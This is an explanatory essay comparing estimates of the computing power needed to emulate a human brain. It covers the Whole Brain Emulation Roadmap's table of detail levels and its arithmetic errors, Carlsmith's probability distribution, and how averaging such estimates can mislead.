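# Worst-case and best-case estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain

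## What a brain compute estimate measures

A brain compute estimate is an estimate of the computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does. It is usually given in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an Oxford University study usually known as the Roadmap, gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much biology the computer model includes, and 10^43 for a model that tracks single molecules. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) quoted the same range of 10^15 to 10^30 and called hardware requirements "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful model needs.

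The American supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. In theory, it could run about 1,700 copies of the 10^15 FLOP/s model at once, while the 10^30 FLOP/s model would need more than 500 billion such machines.

### From neurons to operations

The human brain contains about 10^11 neurons (the usual count is 86 billion), cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping ions in and out. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and a brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels down the neuron's long fibre to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, or one thousand to ten thousand per neuron. At a typical synapse, the arriving spike can release chemicals that drift across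 a narrow gap and push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. Modellers often reduce the size of that push to a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and these changes are a large part of what neuroscientists mean by learning.

A brain compute estimate depends a good deal on how often neurons spike. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, mostly in hospital patients, often show averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at rest, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

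The most common way to estimate the computing power is to multiply such quantities together. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection, which comes to 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His estimate is one of many that Sandberg and Bostrom collected. In 1998, Bostrom assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron and 100 signals per second, and reached about 10^17. Bostrom's signalling rate is 25 to 200 times the resting averages above, so the inputs are open to dispute. But different cell counts, synapse counts and firing rates change the estimate by two or three orders of magnitude at most. The rest of the fifteen orders of magnitude comes from deciding what the model must represent besides neurons and synapses, and how often it must update each thing it represents.

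FLOP/s also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, assumes that the machine has enough of both to keep all its arithmetic units busy. Real machines often don't, so a computer with the right FLOP/s rating may still fail to match the brain. An estimate in FLOP/s assumes only that some amount of floating-point arithmetic could do the same work as the brain, not that the brain itself performs anything like it.

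Estimates in FLOP/s normally assume that the model runs at the speed of a living brain. A model that ran a hundred times slower would need a hundredth of the FLOP/s. The estimates also cover only the computing needed to run a brain model, leaving out the computing needed to produce one, which can be far greater. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise leave out the computing needed to fit a brain model to experimental data because, they say, it varies too much for a reliable general estimate.

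### One brain, any brain, or any program

"What a human brain does" can mean several things, and estimates that seem to disagree sometimes answer different questions.

The most demanding target is a copy of one particular brain, which Sandberg and Bostrom call an individual brain emulation. Its activity must resemble the original's more closely than any other brain's, and it must keep most of the original's memories and skills. If the original is an animal, someone familiar with that animal should be able to recognise it in the emulation. The requirements are looser for a species-generic emulation, which must show the full range of human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn but need not match any particular person.

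Carlsmith asks about a different quantity, which can be called task-matching compute. It is the budget that would be enough for a program to perform any cognitive task that the brain can perform, regardless of how the program works internally. A task here is a specified relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is to read an English description of a complex software problem and produce, within an hour, code that solves it. Another is to take no more than a week to review a paper submitted to the journal *Nature*, and to do it about as well as an average referee.

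An accurate emulation of a competent programmer, running at normal speed, would also write the code, so enough computing power for the emulation is also enough for the task. But the computing power used by a program that writes good code is no guide to how much emulating a programmer would need, because the program may contain nothing that corresponds to a neuron. Anyone who uses a Roadmap figure as the computing power required for human-level performance has therefore chosen one particular way of achieving it, which may need a very large amount.

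Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also mimics the internal causes that produce them. In their formal version, the brain has a state x(t) that changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t), rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states.

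Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer would recall the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a good imitation of the text is weak evidence about anything beyond the text.

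The formal definition is too demanding if taken strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until the two diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that real brains are noisy too and still work. They propose a weaker standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation's future may then differ from the original's, as long as the original could have had that future.

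### Scale separation

An emulation reproduces the causal processes inside the brain at a chosen level of detail, such as populations of neurons, single neurons, parts of neurons or molecules. Choosing a level is justified only if there is scale separation, meaning that one can predict behaviour at that level without modelling smaller processes. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that scale separation can occur when two aspects of a system differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or duration, so that the larger no longer depends on the details of the smaller.

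The first example is a laser. Countless atoms inside it interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but a physicist can accurately compute how the modes of the light grow and decay without following any individual atom. Similarly, software that emulates an old digital computer tracks the bits in memory and what the processor does with them. It can usually ignore the electric currents that carried those bits in the original hardware without losing anything of interest, but the detail needed depends on the purpose. Someone who wanted to reproduce an analogue video effect from the same machine might have to simulate the electronics too.

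Turbulence is the opposite case, because a turbulent fluid has no gap between scales at which a modeller could safely stop. Sandberg and Bostrom say that large-scale prediction is then impossible without simulating the entire microscale. This is a little too strong, since engineers get usable averages, such as the drag on a wing, from fairly coarse models of turbulent flow. They can't use those models to predict the exact course of a particular flow. Similarly, a brain model too coarse to reproduce one person's train of thought might still be good enough to perform a task.

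Nobody has established whether the brain has a gap between scales that would let a model leave out the finer detail, or where that gap lies. Sandberg and Bostrom treat its existence as an assumption of brain emulation and suggest several possible locations. A model might replace the detailed chemistry of a synapse with a simple rule for its effect on signals, or track concentrations of molecules instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could represent small columns of cortex without the individual neurons inside them. They also cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which electrical stimulation of individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so very small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. That result is evidence against averaging too freely over populations of neurons, but it is little evidence about molecules because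 the disturbance was to a whole cell.

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on the scale below which a model can ignore details. A finer model contains more objects and must update them more often. The Roadmap's table ranges from a thousand updates a second for spiking neurons to 10^15 a second for single molecules. If the brain has such a scale, as a digital computer does, a modeller can skip nearly all of that work. If it has none, as with turbulence, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that whole brain emulation is infeasible, because no model at any particular scale would include the right causes.

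### Enough and required

If someone found a level of detail that works and calculated the computing power it needs, the result would be an amount that is enough, but not necessarily the minimum required. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a shorter companion to his main study, explains the difference with a bridge. Suppose you want to build a bridge across the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. If it is made of brick, you can count its bricks and conclude that, say, 100,000 is enough. The minimum is presumably lower, but you can't tell by how much, because you have studied only one example and haven't worked out a limit on how efficient a bridge can be.

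The brain does not work by performing floating-point operations, so the question of how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to it has no clear answer until the person asking says what they want to know. Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" into four groups and finds problems with each, so he asks only how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does.

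The two kinds of claim also need very different evidence. One working program is enough to show that an amount of compute suffices, but showing that it is required means ruling out every program that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. Carlsmith notes that this asymmetry affects his whole investigation, and it also affects the Roadmap's range. A figure for an extremely detailed model is a fairly safe estimate of what would be enough, since such a model is unlikely to omit anything important. But it is poor evidence of what is needed, because the model may include unnecessary detail. A figure for a coarse model is more informative if the model works. If scale separation fails at that level, the figure is only the compute needed to run a model that does not work.

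The computing power required may also change over time. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the first emulations may need finer detail than later ones, because their builders will not yet have learned what they can leave out. A forecast of the first emulation could therefore reasonably use a different number from a forecast of a mature, efficient one.

### Conservative for whom?

High estimates are often called "conservative", but whether they are depends on how they are used. Suppose that emulating a brain needs C operations per second, and that a forecaster, to be safe, uses a larger figure, B. Computers of a given price will reach C before they reach B, so the forecaster's date is an upper bound on when the hardware will be sufficient. By that date, enough computing power may have existed for decades.

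The Roadmap assumes that a dollar buys ten times more computing power every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on the type of computer. At those rates, an emulation that needs 10^30 FLOP/s becomes affordable 55 to 96 years later than one that needs 10^15 FLOP/s.

A high estimate is cautious for a laboratory that is about to buy a computer and wants to be sure its brain model will run, but not for a government that wants laws ready before the first emulation arrives, because it suggests that there is plenty of time. Writers who call an estimate or assumption "conservative" rarely make this distinction. Sandberg and Bostrom call it "conservative" to assume that brain models will grow only through faster computers, not better algorithms, which pushes the predicted date back. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a nematode worm, told Carlsmith that with so much unsettled, one should focus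 on the worst-case, most conservative compute estimates, an approach that guards against promising too much too soon.

Some of this uncertainty is what decision researchers call deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* says uncertainty is deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (2014) credits Lempert, Popper and Bankes with a narrower definition that covers only the model and the probabilities.

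Experts disagree about which model of the brain a compute estimate should be based on. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty of them, and his impression was that much depends on where each one starts. Some start with simple models that have had some success and want strong reasons to add detail, while others, including Larson, start with the brain's full biophysical complexity and want strong reasons to leave anything out.

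## The case for assuming that fine biological detail is needed

When a forecaster does not know how much biological detail a brain model needs, a high estimate of the required computing power seems safer than a low one, because a plan that allows for too little computing power fails, while an overestimate only allows for more than necessary. The strength of this argument depends on how high the estimate is and what the extra computing power would be used for.

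### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of detail, which they adapted from a scheme that John Fiala proposed in May 2007 at the Oxford workshop behind the Roadmap. Level 1 is the coarsest. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the one before it and adds something finer. For levels 3 to 10, they estimate how many things the model must update, how many operations each update takes and how many updates it needs per second. These are their printed figures, including the question marks:

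| Level | What the model represents | Things to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information processing, as in classic AI programs | 100–1,000? | ? | ? | ? |
| 2. Brain regions | Functional areas and the links between them | 10^5 regions, 10^7 connections | ? | ? | ? |
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
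| 4. Spiking model | Firing of single neurons, changing synapses | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5. Compartment model | Voltages, currents and ion channels in pieces of neurons | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolites | Concentrations of small molecules in each compartment | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteins | Protein concentrations and gene expression | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
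| 8. Protein complexes | The states of proteins that have joined together | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9. Location of complexes | Where the complexes sit inside the cell | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of each molecule | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | About 10^26 atoms, or fewer molecules | ? | 10^13–10^20 | ? |

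The last column should be the product of the three before it. In the population model, 10^13 connections link 10^8 groups of neurons. Each connection takes one operation per update, and the model updates 100 times a second, so it needs 10^13 × 1 × 10^2 = 10^15 FLOP/s.

The compartment model divides each of the brain's 10^11 neurons into about 10^4 compartments, or roughly one per synapse, which makes 10^15 compartments in total. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so the model must be updated 10^4 times a second to capture their behavior. At 10^3 operations per compartment per update, the total is 10^15 × 10^4 × 10^3 = 10^22 FLOP/s.

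The metabolite model also tracks about 100 metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and break down, in each of 10^16 compartments. That is 10^18 concentrations, and simulating them takes 10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s.

The metabolite model therefore needs a thousand times as much computing power as the compartment model. It has ten times as many compartments, and the remaining factor of a hundred arises because it uses as many operations for each metabolite as the compartment model uses for a whole compartment.

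The metabolite model also updates every concentration 10,000 times a second. Some of the chemistry inside neurons is fast enough to need this, but much of it is not. Sandberg and Bostrom say elsewhere that most of the body's metabolites take seconds or longer to change, and that gene expression, the process by which cells turn genes into proteins, takes minutes to hours. If updating the 10^19 concentrations at level 7 once a second were enough, the model would need 10^22 FLOP/s instead of 10^26, no more than the compartment model needs. Chemistry may therefore matter even if the published estimates for levels 6 to 8 are too high.

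### Errors in the printed figures

Some of the printed figures are wrong even under their own assumptions. The corrections here come from recalculating with the printed entries, not from a published erratum.

Multiplying the entries for the spiking model gives 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the printed 10^18. The printed result would be right with 10^14 synapses, the lower end of the usual range.

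A larger error affects the compartment model. Another table in the Roadmap collects earlier estimates of the brain's computing power. Its last row gives only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each. Both tables describe 10^15 compartments, but their totals differ by a factor of about 8,000.

The row assumes that each compartment runs the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a 1952 model that computes the ion currents behind a spike, and that this takes 1,200 operations per second. The figure comes from *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004), which compares the computation needed by eleven neuron models. It counts 120 operations for each 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, which is 1,200 per millisecond, not per second. Each compartment therefore needs 1.2 million operations a second, and the total is 10^15 × 1.2 × 10^6 = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Sandberg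 himself uses 1.2 million operations per second for one compartment in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016). The row's memory figure is also wrong. Fourteen bytes for each of 10^15 compartments is about 10^17 bits, but the row gives 10^28, apparently because someone multiplied by the number of neurons twice.

The printed 10^22 for the compartment model is probably ten times too high. The Roadmap lists 10^3 operations "per ms per compartment" but multiplies this by 10^4 updates a second, as though it were the number of operations per update. A second has only 10^3 milliseconds, so the total should be 10^21, which matches the corrected row in the other table. Levels 6 to 8 use the same two numbers and may need the same correction.

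A factor of ten is small in a range this wide, but the two corrections go in opposite directions. Moving from a spiking model to a compartment model multiplies the computing power needed by about 100, rather than by 10,000 as in the printed table. Being cautious about what happens inside neurons therefore takes much less additional computing power than the table suggests.

### What a coarser model might miss

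The best reason for a high default estimate is that the brain uses more than spikes and synapses, and that the rest affects how people think. In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, Thagard (2002) points out that most computer models of the mind treat neurons as electrical devices and ignore their chemistry. He argues that the chemistry not only carries the electrical signals but also changes what each neuron computes, which neurons affect which, and how quickly.

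Each cell contains about a billion protein molecules, and many of them work as switches. Attaching a phosphate group can turn a protein on or off, and one active enzyme can activate hundreds of other molecules. Bray (1995), in *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells*, argues that many proteins seem to exist mainly to transfer and process information. They form chemical circuits that can amplify a signal, combine several signals or store one. Protein circuits control the behaviour of single-celled organisms, which have no neurons.

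Chemicals also let neurons affect each other without sharing a synapse. A neuron in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, can release a hormone that acts on the adrenal glands above the kidneys. The glands then release their own hormones, which travel back in the blood and change how other neurons fire. Nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons release, can spread through the surrounding tissue to many cells at once. Glial cells also affect the firing of nearby neurons, and they outnumber neurons by Thagard's figures, though not by more recent counts. A model that included only synapses would leave out these effects.

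Its timing would be incomplete too. Signals cross an electrical synapse in microseconds and a fast chemical synapse in under two milliseconds. Slow chemical synapses work over seconds, and the effects of some signalling molecules last for hours or days.

Thagard uses drugs and moods to connect all this with thought. Caffeine blocks a chemical that inhibits neurons and can make people better at solving problems. Drugs that prolong the action of serotonin and dopamine relieve depression, and people in a good mood categorise things more flexibly. These examples show that a model without any chemistry would miss something about human thinking. They are weaker evidence that a model must track the chemistry in fine detail, because it might need only a few extra numbers for each region to represent a drug that acts on much of the brain at once. Thagard says that models of the mind need not be molecular,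 and compares models to maps, which need different amounts of detail for different purposes.

Sandberg and Bostrom judge how likely an emulation is to need each item on a similar list. They think it very likely that an emulation's synapses must adapt to recent activity, and that brains use signalling chemicals and ion channels nobody has discovered yet. They rate the need for hormones and chemicals that diffuse between cells "somewhat likely", glial cells "possible" and quantum computation "very unlikely".

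Most of the details likely to be needed would add little computation. Adaptation takes one to three extra numbers per synapse. Glial cells would multiply the memory needed by at least ten, but their calcium signals change over seconds, so the model could update them far less often than neurons. Adding everything on the list that seems likely to be needed would therefore produce a more detailed compartment model that still needs far less than 10^30 FLOP/s.

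Long-term memory could push the figure much higher. Sandberg and Bostrom write that an emulation whose synapses could not change would probably be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form new memories. Lasting changes in synapses depend on gene expression, and in 2008 nobody knew whether a model could reproduce all of these changes without simulating the genes. Researchers had linked about 200 kinds of molecule to them. Much of this chemistry may be redundant, with many reactions serving a few basic functions. But a single protein can take many chemical forms, and if enough of them matter, a model might have to store data on individual protein molecules.

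A mistake about memory would also be hard to notice. A model with the wrong learning rules might fire realistically for a minute, hold a short conversation and only later prove unable to remember it. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly think a model could probably leave out the growth of new neurons if it only had to run faithfully for a few days. Passing a brief test is therefore weak evidence that a coarse model would work for a year.

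### Detail first, shortcuts later

The first people to build an emulation will not yet know which details they can drop. To find out, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest starting from a "gold standard" model at the finest possible resolution, simplifying it step by step, and seeing when its behaviour starts to change. This method requires a detailed model first, so the first working emulation could need far more computing power than a simplified version ten years later.

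The history of neuron models supports this assumption. Hodgkin and Huxley published their equations in 1952. About fifty years later, Izhikevich derived a much simpler model by studying the mathematics of equations like theirs and keeping the features that determine when a neuron fires. Izhikevich reports that his model takes 13 operations per millisecond, about a ninetieth as many as the Hodgkin–Huxley model, and reproduces all 20 of the firing patterns on his list. An even simpler model takes about five operations, but it misses so many of the patterns that he advises against using it in simulations, and someone who had seen only that model could not have known what it was missing.

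The example also shows how much a first estimate can overstate the computing power eventually needed. Izhikevich kept all the firing patterns he was looking for while cutting the computation by a factor of almost 100. His comparison covers only how a neuron responds to a simple electric current, and it leaves out the branches and synapses, which account for much of the computation in a compartment model. If similar shortcuts exist for the rest of the neuron, a high estimate could be right for the first emulation but far too high for every later one.

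The first builders of a human emulation may know more shortcuts if smaller brains have been emulated first. The Roadmap predicts emulations of worms, insects and mice before humans, and each could show what a model can leave out. The gold standard for a mouse would also need much less computing power, since a mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human. By the time anyone attempted a human brain, most of the unnecessary detail might already be gone. The argument for a high first figure is strongest if the project starts with humans, or if human brains depend on details that smaller brains don't.

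### Trading understanding for computing power

Another advantage of fine models is that their builders need to know less about how the brain works as a whole. Writing a program at level 1 or 2 requires working out what each region of the brain computes, which nobody can do today. A program at level 10 mostly needs the laws that govern molecules, which physicists know well. Sandberg and Bostrom say that as models get finer, the understanding needed falls steeply while the computing power needed rises steeply.

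A finely detailed emulation would need a database of the brain's parts and a set of rules for how each part changes over time. If the parts and rules are right, memories and habits should appear on their own, even if the builders have no idea how the brain produces them. Forecasters who expect computers to improve faster than neuroscience therefore have a good reason to plan for a fine model. It might become possible first because it needs enormous computers but little insight into how the brain as a whole works.

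But the builders would then have to measure far more. The Roadmap estimates that the state of a compartment model fills 10,000 terabytes, that of a metabolite model a million terabytes, and that of a model of single molecules about 3 × 10^14 terabytes. Much of that information has to come from a real brain. In 2008, electron microscopy appeared to be the only method that had enough resolution to trace synapses, and it revealed little about their chemistry. Detailed models already tend to have many parameters that nobody has measured. Adding 100 metabolites to each compartment and guessing their concentrations increases the computing power a model needs without making it more reliable. Sandberg and Bostrom also admit that builders need some understanding of function to recognise which data matter.

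### Buying too much and buying too little

An advantage of planning for a high figure is that a computer built for the finer model can also run the coarser one. If a laboratory builds a machine for the metabolite model, at 10^25 FLOP/s, and then discovers that a compartment model at 10^22 would have been enough, it can run a thousand emulations instead of one. If it builds a machine for 10^22 FLOP/s and then discovers that it needs 10^25, its emulation will run a thousand times slower than a living brain and take almost three years to simulate one day.

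The second laboratory still gets something for its money, because a slow emulation can think. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to be slow if computing power is scarce. But a slow emulation could not hold a conversation or control a robot, and testing whether it could learn a new skill might take decades. If the machine also had too little memory for the finer model, it could not run the model at all.

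However, the first laboratory bought about a thousand times more computing power than it needed. That might be acceptable if the machine were cheap, but 10^22 FLOP/s is already almost 6,000 times the speed of El Capitan, and 10^25 is almost six million times. A laboratory that insisted on the larger machine might never start, while its rival could build the smaller one and, if that failed, use what it learned to decide what to buy next. The argument from spare capacity also works for any figure, however large, so it cannot be used to choose between 10^25 and 10^30.

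### What the workshop participants expected

The Roadmap favours a more moderate level of detail than its upper figures suggest. At the 2007 workshop, the organisers informally asked participants how much detail an emulation would need, and the consensus seemed to be levels 4 to 6, from spiking models to metabolites. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough. Two others suggested that an emulation might need parts of levels 8 and 9, at least at first, but expected most of a mature emulation to run at levels 4 and 5.

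Fiala thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what makes one brain different from another. He thought it would probably need level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers and unreliable synapses contribute to the brain's computation. Other participants thought capturing even individual differences would require level 5.

Sandberg and Bostrom centre their study on levels 4 to 6 rather than the worst case, though they allow that finer levels may be necessary. Their main conclusion about computing power, that human emulation should be possible before mid-century, applies only if a compartment model is enough. The figure of 10^30 in their table is not the Roadmap's estimate, since at most two of the participants might have defended it, and only for the earliest emulations.

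The poll is not strong evidence in itself. The Roadmap names only thirteen participants, and several of them were experts in computing or nanotechnology, not the brain. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation are also more likely than most to think it feasible, which may bias the result towards the coarser levels. Even if the consensus is right, it spans 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s as printed, a ten-million-fold range.

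### Other cautious figures

Other authors have arrived at high figures in different ways, and their figures are high by very different standards.

Ray Kurzweil gave two estimates in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Kurzweil assumed about 10^16 signals across synapses each second and 10^3 calculations for each signal, so emulating a brain would take 10^19 calculations per second. He thought that 10^16 would be enough to match what every brain region does, because reproducing a region's function takes far less computing than reproducing its neurons. His estimate for emulation is a thousand times higher, but it only equals the corrected figure for a spiking model, which is near the bottom of the range that the workshop favoured.

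Thagard estimated 10^23 calculations per second, in reply to Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had predicted that computers would match human intelligence within a few decades. He counted each of the 10^17 protein molecules he estimated to be in the brain's neurons as a small processor, then multiplied by a million for the hormonal connections a neuron might have. He said that the million was a supposition, because he did not know how to estimate the number of these connections.

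Thagard miscalculates the number of proteins, which he describes as a billion times 100 billion. That is 10^20, not 10^17, so his method should give 10^26. The Roadmap lists his estimate without correcting the error. A more serious problem is that the factor of a million is a guess at how many neurons one neuron can influence through hormones, but he applies it to every protein. Applying it to neurons would give 10^11 × 10^6 = 10^17. Since the result depends so much on what one counts as a processor, it is safer to rely on his evidence that chemistry matters than on his figure.

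In a reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, Sandberg recalls that he used 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP/s in a 2009 post "just to be on the safe side". This range happens to match the printed figures for compartment and metabolite models. Krauss had argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would use more than 10 terawatts, and that thinking machines were therefore a long way off. Sandberg worked backwards from the 10 terawatts and found that Krauss must have assumed between 4 × 10^20 and 10^22 operations a second, depending on the computer's efficiency, which is more than most published estimates. He observed that the energy calculation "will give you any answer you want" if you start by assuming a number of operations.

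He did not think that a high figure made Krauss's conclusion cautious either. He wrote that it is more cautious to accept that something may work and then look into the consequences than to say that it won't work, which people often assume is the cautious position.

### Where to stop

The most serious objection to a high default is that the argument for it gives no reason to stop at any particular level of detail. Suppose a forecaster chooses 10^22 FLOP/s because details finer than neurons might matter. Metabolites might matter too, which would raise the estimate to 10^25, and so might proteins, the places where proteins gather, and single molecules. The same reason applies at every step, and nobody can prove that the next level is irrelevant. A forecaster who follows this reasoning to 10^43 is predicting that no one will ever emulate a brain, without having learned anything new about brains.

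Some proponents of quantum theories of the mind believe that the brain computes with microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. One estimate that Sandberg and Bostrom cite is 10^28 FLOP/s if the microtubules are ordinary computing elements. If each microtubule instead held one quantum bit, and all 10^16 of them worked together, no ordinary computer could simulate them. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that if the parts of a neuron could compute that much, it would be hard to explain why animals have large brains, since neurons use so much energy. They also cite a calculation by Max Tegmark that quantum states in the brain would break down about ten orders of magnitude too quickly to affect the activity of neurons.

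Supporters of a high default can answer, using scale separation, that raising the estimate stops being cautious beyond some point. If the brain has scale separation at some level, modeling it in finer detail than that requires more computing power without making the estimate safer. If the brain has none, Sandberg and Bostrom's argument implies that a larger computer would not help.

The idea of scale separation answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't establish the scale at which separation occurs. Sandberg and Bostrom include the atomic scale among the possibilities, so the idea alone is compatible with figures above 10^40.

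The brain's energy use limits how much irreversible computation it can perform, because any device must give off a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit, when it erases one bit of information. Sandberg divides the brain's 20 watts by this minimum and concludes that the brain can perform at most 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second. His value for the limit is less than half the correct one at body temperature, and the correct value lowers the maximum to about 7 × 10^21. A model that runs at 10^30 FLOP/s would perform over a hundred million times as many operations. Nearly all of those operations would go into calculating how molecules move, which happens in a real brain without any calculation. This suggests that there are large shortcuts to find, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the computing power needed for the first emulation, because a builder who knew no shortcut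 might still have to do the calculation.

To choose a stopping point, a forecaster has to ask whether anyone has named a process at each extra level that changes behaviour and that a coarser model could not summarise. Ion channels and the branches of neurons are strong candidates, which is a good reason to plan for a compartment model. The chemicals that alter mood and attention justify adding some of level 6, though probably not 100 metabolites updated 10,000 times a second. The case for levels 7 and 8 depends mainly on whether a model can reproduce long-term memory with simple rules for synapses. At level 9, the best candidate is the way proteins cluster at membranes, which probably helps synapses work reliably despite containing so few molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think a model may need only the statistics of these clusters.

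## The case for a probability distribution instead of a single default

Nobody knows what level of detail a brain model needs, so forecasters can assign a probability to each plausible level, work out the forecast for each, and report the resulting distribution. A single default hides this uncertainty from everyone who uses the forecast. A forecaster who enters only 10^22 FLOP/s, or only 10^15, is treating every other figure as impossible.

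### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith's preferred range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. In his judgement, a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could probably match the brain's performance if someone wrote suitable software for it, and he puts the chance that matching the brain's performance requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He does not give finer probabilities because they would depend on how efficient a program could possibly be, which he did not investigate.

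In an appendix he does give finer probabilities for something narrower. He imagines a model that can perform the brain's tasks and has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same part as its biological counterpart. The units can have internal structure, and the model can contain other things as well. These are his probabilities for the minimum computing power that would run it:

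| FLOP/s | Probability | Running total | What would put the answer here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | 15% | Less than one operation per spike crossing a synapse, or neurons that fire very rarely on average |
| 10^13–10^15 | 30% | 45% | About one operation per spike crossing a synapse, with learning and everything else adding little |
| 10^15–10^17 | 30% | 75% | A further factor of 100 for learning and more complicated neurons |
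| 10^17–10^21 | 20% | 95% | Important changes at every synapse many times a second, or neurons that only very large networks can imitate |
| Above 10^21 | 5% | 100% | Mistaken arguments from the brain's energy use, or processes that are cheap in chemistry and expensive in arithmetic |

The median is slightly above 10^15. The table gives a 45% chance that 10^15 is enough, whereas his overall judgement put the chance at more than half. The two are consistent because the overall judgement covers any program that does the job, and he finds it very plausible that a program could do the job without modelling every neuron and synapse.

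Carlsmith saw little strong evidence that a model needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s, but he gives that possibility 25%, partly for biological reasons and partly because of the limits of his own inquiry. A fair number of experts would probably name a figure between 10^17 and 10^21, and he may have made a mistake that he has not noticed. He also gives some probability to figures below 10^13. His impression is that many experts would consider them too low, but someone may still find simplifications that current theories do not contain. His distribution therefore accounts for the worry behind the high default by giving a probability of about 5% to anything above 10^21.

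He asks readers to treat these numbers as tentative because his training is in philosophy, the numbers kept changing in the final stages of the project, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates. The 5% also applies to a model that performs the brain's tasks, not to a copy of a particular person.

### One number from many

Many forecasting models accept only one figure for brain compute, so people with a distribution may be tempted to reduce it to an average. The result depends heavily on which type of average they use. The example below applies invented weights to five figures: the bottom of Carlsmith's preferred range and the Roadmap's printed totals for the population, spiking, compartment and metabolite models.

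| FLOP/s | Invented weight | Running total | Weight × exponent | Weight × FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10% | 10% | 1.30 | 10^12 |
| 10^15 | 40% | 50% | 6.00 | 4 × 10^14 |
| 10^18 | 30% | 80% | 5.40 | 3 × 10^17 |
| 10^22 | 15% | 95% | 3.30 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| 10^25 | 5% | 100% | 1.25 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Sum | 100% | | 17.25 | About 5 × 10^23 |

The median is 10^15 FLOP/s, where the running total reaches half. The mean exponent is 17.25, which corresponds to about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The arithmetic mean of the FLOP/s figures themselves is about 5 × 10^23. These three "central" figures all come from the same set of beliefs, yet the largest is 500 million times the smallest.

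More than 99% of the arithmetic mean comes from the 5% weight on the metabolite model. If that 5% were on 10^30 instead of 10^25, the arithmetic mean would rise to 5 × 10^28, while the median would not change and the mean exponent would rise only to 17.5. Even a weight of one in a thousand on the Roadmap's single-molecule model, at 10^43, would raise the arithmetic mean to 10^40. So a forecaster who rejects the worst case as a default and builds a careful distribution can still end up close to the worst case by using the distribution's expected value, and the mistake is easy to miss because an expected value sounds like a compromise.

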